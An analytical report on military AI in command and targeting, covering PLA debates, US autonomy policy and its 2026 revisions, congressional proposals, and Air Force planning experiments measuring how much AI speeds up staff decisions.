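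Many of the writers worried about training data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has few records of modern combat on which to train a model, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data exists only on paper. Labeling real combat data would also be a problem. If a vehicle burned and nobody knows whether it was a launcher or a decoy, a model can't learn the difference from that example.

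Some authors suggested simulated data as a remedy, and a system like the one at Xi'an could be used to produce it. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. If they assume that an enemy brigade stops moving when it loses its headquarters, the brigade will stop in all 10,000 scenarios, and a model trained on them will learn that striking headquarters works. Adding more scenarios built on the same assumption would increase the model's confidence without testing whether the assumption is true.

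The same authors doubted that commanders should trust the models. They wrote that AI could not explain its recommendations well, that an enemy could fool it with doctored inputs, and that people might rely on it too much. Others worried that the PLA lacked good standards for testing. A drone that works alone may fail as part of a swarm, so testers have to check each drone and then the whole swarm. They also can't reproduce every wartime situation. Several authors feared that unreliable systems would kill civilians, hit friendly troops or start an unintended war.

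Like part of Johnson's case, the complaint that AI can handle only narrow tasks is less convincing now that general models have improved. But better models do not make up for missing combat records, and they still need testing.

Bresnick's sample can't show how common such doubts are in the PLA. He found the articles by searching for AI together with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons", "strategic stability" and "weapon". That search would favour authors who already had the dangers of war in mind, and might miss a staff officer writing about planning software. But criticising the PLA in print can damage a career in China, so authors may have softened or omitted their complaints. Still, the articles show that Chinese specialists could publish serious objections to military AI, and that some of these specialists worked for the armed forces.

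### Central control

The PLA answers to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and its leaders prefer to make decisions at the top. Kania describes a habit of "skip-echelon command", in which senior commanders use modern communications to bypass the levels below them and direct small units. Western-style mission command is harder for the PLA because its leaders do not trust junior officers' judgment. Probasco and colleagues think this mistrust is one reason the PLA wants decision-support software.

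Machine speed makes centralized command harder. Suppose a headquarters controls 40 missile batteries and each finds three targets an hour. If the commander must approve every strike, he has to decide 120 cases an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If software triples the number of targets, he has ten seconds for each. He can let requests pile up and lose the speed the software provides, or let battery officers decide even though he distrusts them. He can also write rules in advance and let software apply them.

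A leader who wants central control may find the rules attractive. Software applies the same instructions in every battery and has no ambitions of its own, so automating decisions could feel like giving up less power than trusting a captain to make them. This is the best argument for expecting the PLA to automate command further than other armed forces do.

There is also a good argument that the PLA won't delegate to machines. Kania thought that its leaders' reluctance to delegate to people might extend to machines. A system that behaves unexpectedly also threatens their control, and a faulty rule would fail in 40 batteries at once. Political loyalty is one of several reasons a Party army might hesitate to depend on AI for advice. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party. Bresnick has also argued that centralised decision-making may limit how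 well the PLA can use decision-support systems. If a general has to approve every recommendation, a battery gains little from receiving it quickly.

AI could also make the general more powerful. With better summaries and a direct link to each unit, he could direct more of the battle personally and leave less to the colonels in between. A person would still approve each strike, but that person would be the general, who is much further from the target and has less time and local knowledge than the officer he replaced.

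### Does China automate while America keeps people in charge?

Kania gave some support to this contrast in 2017, when she thought the PLA might be less averse to taking people out of the loop if doing so gave it an advantage. She also found little Chinese discussion of the legal and ethical problems, whereas American officials had been cautious about machines that decide to use force. But she thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon, partly because of its preference for central control.

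Later evidence has weakened the contrast between Chinese and American approaches. The Chinese writers Bresnick studied discussed civilian deaths, loss of control and escalation, and some of their articles dealt directly with ethics and law. He judged their doubts to be largely in line with those of the US Defense Department. The Chinese terms for a human "in" and "on" the loop also seem to come from American writing. American forces already leave people out of individual firing decisions when they run the Patriot air defense system in automatic mode.

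Public evidence suggests that American and Chinese forces have different motives for adopting AI. American forces have mainly presented it as a way for a trusted staff to do more. In China, part of the appeal is that AI might make up for officers whom their leaders don't trust. This difference could matter because a commander who installs software because he doubts his staff is less likely to listen when they say it is wrong. But the evidence for the Chinese motive comes largely from outside analysts, and nobody has published a comparison of how Chinese and American officers behave when they disagree with a machine.

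Each side has also described the other as pulling ahead. In October 2021 the Financial Times reported a former Pentagon software chief's view that the United States had already lost the AI contest to China. Most writers in Bresnick's sample, from the same period, thought the United States was ahead in military AI, and a group at Tsinghua University described China's military AI as still in its infancy. Kania had earlier found PLA writers worried that American advances would open a "generational gap" or lead to a technological surprise attack. By the end of 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon was telling Congress that China had been catching up in generative AI.

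Both fears can be sincere, because each military knows its own failures in detail but sees mostly its rival's announcements. An American officer who has watched a data-sharing project stall may read about 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds but not about the paper records in Dalian, and a Chinese engineer may read about an American test but not about the repairs that followed. People on both sides may also stress a rival's progress to secure funding. Kania expected that parts of the PLA might use intelligentisation to compete for resources, and American services and contractors have their own budgets to defend.

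## What does American doctrine require of the human?

The Pentagon's written policy has never required that a person always be in the loop when American forces use AI, though officials often say that one is. The main rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It permits weapons that choose their own targets, as long as their design and testing meet certain standards and, in most cases, senior officials approve them. It applies much less to the planning and targeting software that headquarters use every day. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered an update of the directive, and committees in Congress drafted rules of their own.

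### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The text does not use the phrase "human in the loop" or define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that called the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It adds that judgment does not mean manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by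 deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, then leave the rest to the machine.

If an officer orders a drone to destroy the missile launcher reloading in the wood, he has selected the target, and the directive classes the drone as semi-autonomous even if it steers itself. If he orders it to destroy any launcher of that model within a ten-kilometre square during the next hour, the drone selects the target and counts as an autonomous weapon. Under the directive's glossary, a person can select a particular formation of tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank. The directive allows both orders, but in the second the officer uses his judgment to choose the model, the area and the hour, and he may never see the launcher that the drone finds.

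The drone must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators need training, a display they can understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the directive sets no minimum time for an operator to think, and its central requirement concerns what the design allows, not what an operator does in a particular strike. An officer who approves a strike without reading the evidence does not break that requirement, although a separate clause obliges him to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

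An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before forces receive it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

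American policy exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as missiles when an attack comes too fast or in large numbers. The policy therefore already allows machines to respond to incoming missiles at their own speed.

The Pentagon has disclosed little about the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Without records of which weapons officials rejected or delayed, outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are in practice.

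### Software that recommends targets

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which on a plain reading leaves out Maven and similar software. This boundary is odd because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that such software can also perform, such as pointing out potential targets to an operator and ranking the ones he has selected. The directive applies if a missile battery's own computer ranks the targets, but probably doesn't if a program at headquarters ranks the same targets and sends the battery a list.

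Suppose the headquarters program proposes a building as a target, an officer accepts after ten seconds, and a guided bomb flies to it. The bomb counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. The directive contains no test of how the officer selected it or whether ten seconds was long enough to reach a different conclusion.

The House Armed Services Committee wants to close this gap. Its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the rules to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, including software for planning and for matching weapons to targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change", which suggests that the directive barely covers such software at present.

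*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes a narrower change that would classify software as an autonomous weapon if it could select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover a future system that assigns hundreds of drones to targets by itself. It would not cover Maven as long as a person approves each strike, so it would not address the problem of officers who approve too readily.

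The Pentagon's broadest written standard for software that only recommends has been a set of five ethical principles from February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means staff exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for what the AI does. "Traceable" means the people who work with a system understand it well enough and can audit its methods and data. "Governable" means they can switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend. The principles do not name anyone who must approve planning software before a headquarters starts using it.

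### Decision advantage

The Pentagon usually justifies AI in command by citing "decision advantage", the ability to understand a situation and act on it sooner and better than an opponent. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is its programme for connecting the sensors, headquarters and weapons of every service and of allies. Software on this network is supposed to find and sort information so that commanders can decide. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, decided to make Maven a formal programme with stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS now regards Maven as effectively the backbone of CJADC2, although each service is still building its own command software on top of Maven or beside it.

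Officials present these systems as aids to human decision-making. In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced a network of AI agents for commanders and promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

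Directive 3000.09 has a category for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, as a Patriot battery does in automatic mode. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that another official said the department maintains in the directive that an operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities, a statement the directive does not contain.

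The Pentagon's more careful assurance is that a person is in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Its value depends on what counts as a decision. If software puts together 40 targets and a commander approves the list with one signature, a person was in the loop, but the commander may have considered the list only as a whole. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not ensure control when AI leaves people less time to step in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

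### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now also calls the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used it to call for an "AI-first" force and declared that "speed wins". He told his staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave exactly as its users intend. Project leaders must report how quickly they field systems and how long their operational cycles are. New AI models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release. One of the seven leading projects, Agent Network, covers AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

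The strategy's published text mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment. It therefore does not support the conclusion in Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* that the strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The Congressional Research Service was still describing the requirement as current policy in late March. The strategy also has a classified annex, and the public cannot rule out that it addresses the requirement.

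The strategy could still weaken the requirement indirectly. Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, which presumably includes the 2020 principles. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board may be able to waive parts of it. Under the directive itself, the deputy secretary can waive senior review.

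Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" of the models. Anthropic, which supplied its model Claude for classified networks, would not drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

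Anthropic's terms were stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. If every contract allows any lawful use, suppliers can no longer add their own limits. The law and Pentagon policy then determine how soldiers may use the models, and the administration was about to reopen that policy.

### The order to update the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum calls this an update, though some reports described it as a rewrite, and it does not instruct him to drop the judgment standard.

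The memorandum's definitions suggest a looser kind of control. AI must be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy this without approving anything beforehand. The memorandum criticises rival countries for neglecting "appropriate human oversight" but does not define how much oversight American forces should exercise. It also requires that no company be able, without the government's approval, to switch off or substantially alter an AI system that troops rely on.

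By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published a revised directive, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. A law requires it to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but does not require it to tell anyone else.

### The unreleased targeting manual

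The Pentagon had already made an important change in April, when it quietly approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual that sets out how the services choose what to strike. Bloomberg revealed this in June, in a report that NDTV also ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new edition is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

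A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It foresees a move to AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and adds that the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Allen and Husain made much the same forecast in a 2017 magazine article, but this chapter is part of a manual on how officers should do their jobs.

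The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise anyone to use a particular weapon. A fully autonomous weapon would still need review under Directive 3000.09, unless it was exempt or received a waiver. The manual also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation cannot replace human thinking. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames, so work on it may have begun well before Hegseth's January strategy.

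When Bloomberg asked for comment, the Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may be true today, but in the manual, the Pentagon's own planners expect the practice to change.

### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft would turn the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Pentagon policy into law. The Barrier Removal Board could not then waive it, because the board has no power to waive requirements set by statute.

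*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would also require that people be able to supervise autonomous systems, step in, and take manual control if something fails. Each system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use this record to see whether the software had misread an image or had worked correctly from an old map. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but allow it to help choose nuclear targets.

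NOTUS reports that the Senate text would also cover the use of AI to plan attacks but does not explain what human judgment would look like. Most of the detail concerns what the machine must provide, such as a log and a way to stop it. A hurried officer could have all of that and still exercise very little judgment. The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon, but because it extends to targeting software, it might affect more of the work staffs do every day.

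Congress had apparently not passed the bill by early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still reported doubts about its contents. The bill lapses if Congress does not finish it before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Its ideas would probably return, because the autonomy provisions in the Senate draft largely follow a bill that Jack Reed introduced with fellow Democrat Chris Coons. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee.

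### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. He complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command would supply drones and other robotic systems to all the services.

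The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and 7 January for sending the president a choice of commander. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the National Law Review, however, the president can create the command and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation.

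This could affect how carefully the Pentagon tests the weapons, but it does not change who may approve a strike. The Senate draft proposes a similar command and would give it authority over operational testing. The organisation responsible for getting autonomous systems to the troops quickly would therefore also help decide whether those systems were ready.

### The argument over looser rules

Supporters of looser rules say that delay also kills people. If drone attacks kill one soldier a month at a base and a new counter-drone gun waits six months for approval, six soldiers die during the wait, even if each office is careful. Hegseth applied this reasoning in a 28 September memo on counter-drone systems, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system,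 and lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.

CSIS reports that Russia is already using fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and argues that the United States cannot learn as quickly by deliberating. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," its analysts write. But they also say that nobody has yet fielded a drone that handles an entire mission by itself. They recommend experimenting now in American exercises and evaluating how the systems behave, which supports testing earlier but not testing less.

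More automation might also prevent some mistakes, and a rule that slowed down that kind of automation would not protect anyone. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could, for example, check a proposed target against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to look at.

These are good reasons to hurry, but they don't show that Directive 3000.09 is slowing the Pentagon down. Supervised defences against missiles and drones are already exempt from senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for other weapons. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by publishing how long weapons have waited for approval. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

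Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, is less confident. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June he warned that a hurried update could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces and civilians. American forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to use their airspace, and he was concerned that a host government might withdraw both after an autonomous weapon killed its citizens, a risk that rarely comes up in debates about speed. An enemy who knew this could try to trick a poorly tested system into causing such an incident, which would gain him far more than making the weapon miss. Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support software.

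Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but they object that the Pentagon has sped up adoption without building the capacity to test what it adopts. Older military AI did one job and stayed the same after testing, whereas general models do many jobs and change with each release, so test results go out of date quickly. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company released a model every three months, testers would receive one about every 11 days. With 30 days to deploy each model, they would usually be working on two or three at once.

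They also complain that NSPM-11 makes assurance a priority but assigns it no office and no money. The point about the office is a little harsh, since the memorandum gives the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, 120 days to propose standard testing methods. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the funds. But testing methods are of little use without people to apply them, and money is moving from testing to drones. According to Liang, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops drones, was about $54 billion, up from $225 million when the group began in late 2025.

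Poor testing can also leave the Pentagon with less of the speed it wants. Kane and Chaudhry expect operators who don't know where a model goes wrong to learn not to trust it and then work around it.

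## How much faster does AI make staff planning?

AI sped up single tasks by sevenfold to 400-fold in published results from the US Air Force's planning experiments, but each task fills only part of a staff's day. When the Air Force linked three such tasks in 2026, one crew completed five or six times as much work as before. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a whole headquarters.

The Air Force calls the experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It ran three in 2025, all at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. In each sprint, several software companies and a team of military coders had about two weeks to build tools for one kind of decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, tried the tools and told the coders what was wrong.

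### DASH-1: working out what could be done

The first sprint, in April 2025, dealt with working out which responses are possible, permitted and worth trying when something new turns up, such as an enemy launcher or a friendly aircraft low on fuel. American and Canadian battle managers went through one simulated battle with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official press release, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error". If that means errors were equally common per answer, someone would also have to catch three times as many wrong solutions.

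The crews did the unaided run first, so they had already practised on this kind of problem when they got the software. Researchers often control for this by having half the participants start with the tool. Practice could explain some of the sevenfold gain, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The figures also came from an "initial analysis", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

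### DASH-2: matching weapons to targets

In July the crews had to choose the best available weapon for each target. This is slow when a strike needs weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft gathering intelligence and a data link between them. Senior Airman Besner Carranza, who took part, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the crew needed about 10 minutes without AI.

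Major General Robert Claude gave different figures in September. He said people had written three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI tools had written ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided the times by the number of plans and got 320 seconds per plan for people and 0.8 seconds for the software, a 400-fold difference. A commander's wait for a set of options would fall 120-fold, from 16 minutes to eight seconds.

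Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the sprint, told DefenseScoop that the machines were only 16 times faster. The Air Force has not explained the difference between his figure and Claude's. Ohlund may have been counting the time people spent working with the tool, since 16 minutes of work would still take a full minute at that rate.

Officials also described the AI's accuracy differently. The press release *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley) put it on par with human performance. Claude said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", with subtle mistakes such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts could be true if the human plans were just as flawed, but the Air Force published no human error rate for DASH-2. It did disclose that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share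 of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

Claude blamed the two-week deadline and said that a system for real use would take longer to build. For the foreseeable future, he expected a human in the loop to check the plans and make the decision.

### DASH-3: drafting whole courses of action

The third sprint, in September, was harder. A plan to send a bomber, for example, also had to cover its route, its refuelling and the support to get it past air defences. British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians, and some of the problems were obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

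People typically took around 19 minutes, and the Air Force judged 48 percent of their options viable and tactically valid. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the AI systems could produce options in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable. Ohlund described the software as "up to 90% faster", but cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent would leave nearly two minutes, not under one. Even a tenfold gain would be large, though, and this time the best software also produced viable options much more often than people did.

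Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for the Breaking Defense article *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and weapons data they knew. Before the experiment, people and software received the same 20 or so pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered some of the material under pressure, while the best AI tools retained all of it.

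The company behind the 97 percent score had also done a lot of preparation, putting all the data into a standard form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance for its software. The 19-to-one comparison leaves out the time this work takes, and in a war somebody would have to repeat the work whenever the guidance or the enemy's weapons changed.

Six companies supplied tools, and the Air Force published the accuracy of only the best one. Picking the best tool after seeing the results tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose six tools each produce workable plans 80 percent of the time, and each submits 30 plans. By luck alone, the best of the six will usually score close to 90 percent. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

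The Air Force has not published a paper on the experiment. It has not said how many plans each side produced, who scored them, or whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. The simulation also could not fully model weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. This matters because weather had caused one of the errors Claude described in DASH-2.

DASH-3 is good evidence that well-prepared software can beat stressed people at drafting plans for unfamiliar problems, but weaker evidence that it can beat experienced planners working on their own specialty with their own systems. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

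### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force chained the three tasks in an experiment called MASH. One tool identified options for dealing with a target, another matched weapons to it, and a third added supporting aircraft and other help. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them. Members of the US Space Force worked in the crews for the first time.

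In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier. With the software, the team completed five or six in about the same time, or about one every ten minutes.

This is one officer's estimate, and the team had a week's practice in between. But it may be the most useful figure in the series because it covers people and software working through several steps together. It is far smaller than the 400-fold figure for drafting plans. In DefenseScoop's July article on MASH, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and gave no accuracy figures.

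The Air Force announced the results of another DASH round on 8 September, again without figures for speed or accuracy. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during play. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command but harder to score, because two experienced officers can disagree about whether a plan takes too much risk. A figure like "97 percent viable" would therefore depend more on who scored the plans.

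### One fast step in a slow process

A headquarters gains little from speeding up a step that takes up little of its time. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the decision cycle that the software accelerates, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If the whole cycle used to take one unit of time, the accelerated part now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. The new cycle length is the sum of the two, and the speed-up is one divided by that sum.

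The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, and one of those is drafting courses of action. If all 13 took equal time, drafting's share of the total, p, would be 1/13. Drafting 400 times as fast would then make the whole process about 8 percent faster. Making drafting instantaneous would add almost nothing, because the other 12 steps would still take just as long.

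The Air Force has not published how long each step takes, so p could be much larger. The table shows how many times faster the whole cycle becomes for three values of p and three of the speed-ups that officials and reporters have quoted.

| Share of the cycle accelerated | 7-fold gain | 16-fold gain | 400-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 13 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Half | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
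| 90 percent | 4.38 | 6.40 | 9.78 |

Using AI for more of the cycle usually saves more time than making one tool faster. A sevenfold speedup on 90 percent of the work saves more time than a 400-fold speedup on half of it. This is a good reason for the Air Force to link tools together, as it did in MASH. If the MASH software's running time was negligible, about a sixth of the old hour remained by Sochia's figures, presumably spent mostly on reading, choosing and entering data.

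The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. When staffs overlap the steps, speeding up one that nobody is waiting for saves no time. But a better first draft might save an hour of corrections later, which the formula leaves out.

In an Army exercise in Hawaii in November 2025, new technology sped up the messages about targets, but approval to fire became a bottleneck, taking around an hour in some cases. The delay came from what Defense One's *How the Army's most tech-forward units are practicing for war* (2025) calls a "reluctance to assume risk on fires".

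General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, concluded from this that the Army had introduced the technology without updating the process. A supporter of hyperwar could go further and cite it as proof that people are the slow part. But an hour's wait may mean that an officer is thinking hard about the target or that the request is sitting in a queue.

### The time it takes to check

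Software can also create work for the people who receive its output. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check each course of action. Checking the ten that the AI produced in DASH-2 would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people needed to write three themselves.

Someone should check the human plans too, which adds six minutes and brings the manual route to 22. The AI route then saves less than two minutes, although it gives the commander seven more options. If the officer checks only the software's three top-ranked plans, the AI route takes just over six minutes, making it about three and a half times faster than the manual route. Most of the time saved therefore depends on trusting the software's ranking enough to leave the other seven plans unchecked.

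In DASH-2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent two minutes on each solution would need ten hours to check those for a single problem. No officer would do that, so the ranking in effect determines which solutions an officer considers.

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a similar arrangement as "human-on-the-loop". The computer would make, prioritise and sequence all the recommendations, and the person would "just make some final decisions". This person is still in the loop by the usual definition, but Ohlund's use of the term conveys how much of the choice the software has already made.

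Better accuracy reduces the need for checking but doesn't remove it. If each plan independently has a 97 percent chance of being workable, about one in four batches of ten plans will contain at least one unworkable plan, and the officer doesn't know in advance which batch or which plan it will be.

Two minutes may also be too short. *The Machine Staff*, an essay published by War on the Rocks in autumn 2026, argues that reviewing a polished recommendation is a different task from building one. A planner who has spent 19 minutes on a route knows why it avoids a certain valley, but a reviewer has to work that out from the finished plan. Coherent writing can also make a weak assumption harder to spot.

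### Planning games at military colleges

In a July 2025 US Army War College game about the Pacific, a fast AI draft slowed a team down. The officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

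A team that saves 19 minutes of drafting gains nothing if it then spends 30 minutes on a plan it cannot carry out. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this mistake to automation bias and anchoring, or letting the first proposal shape everything that follows. They advise planners to think a problem through before giving it to the software, which takes longer but makes them more likely to spot a bad answer.

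Their second case is less persuasive. In an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack, neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the scenario didn't mention. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI by its design cannot reason about situations without precedent. But one omission by a model from 2024, which the students also made, can't support a claim about all such systems. They call their own evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They had no matching team without AI, so they cannot show how often officers would have anchored on a colleague's bad idea instead.

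The Army's Command and General Staff College got a better result on 12 November 2025. Thirty-two officers in two groups tested their plans for a Pacific campaign in a wargame, with AI working out the outcome of each move. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), written by organisers and participants, reports nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand managed one or two. The wording suggests that nine was the combined total, in which case each group played four or five turns, two to five times as many as a group working by hand.

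The software identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed, and the officers corrected the software when it underestimated the enemy's missile salvos. The officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to check results that typically ran to 800 to 1,200 words. Reading that much takes three to five minutes at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute, so a group must either have read the results before meeting or skimmed them.

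The organisers had given the software tables of missile probabilities, a grid because it handled maps poorly, and a fixed format for every order. Earlier versions without these aids had lost track of the situation or favoured the American side. The officers had spent three days developing their plans before the game began, so a faster wargame shortened only the last part of the work.

Officers who have an AI tool may not use it much. The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model during four planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found that the students used it most at the start, when they were analysing the mission, and less as planning went on. They often preferred to ask one another. An artillery officer was much keener on the tool when planning supplies or information operations than when planning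 in his own field.

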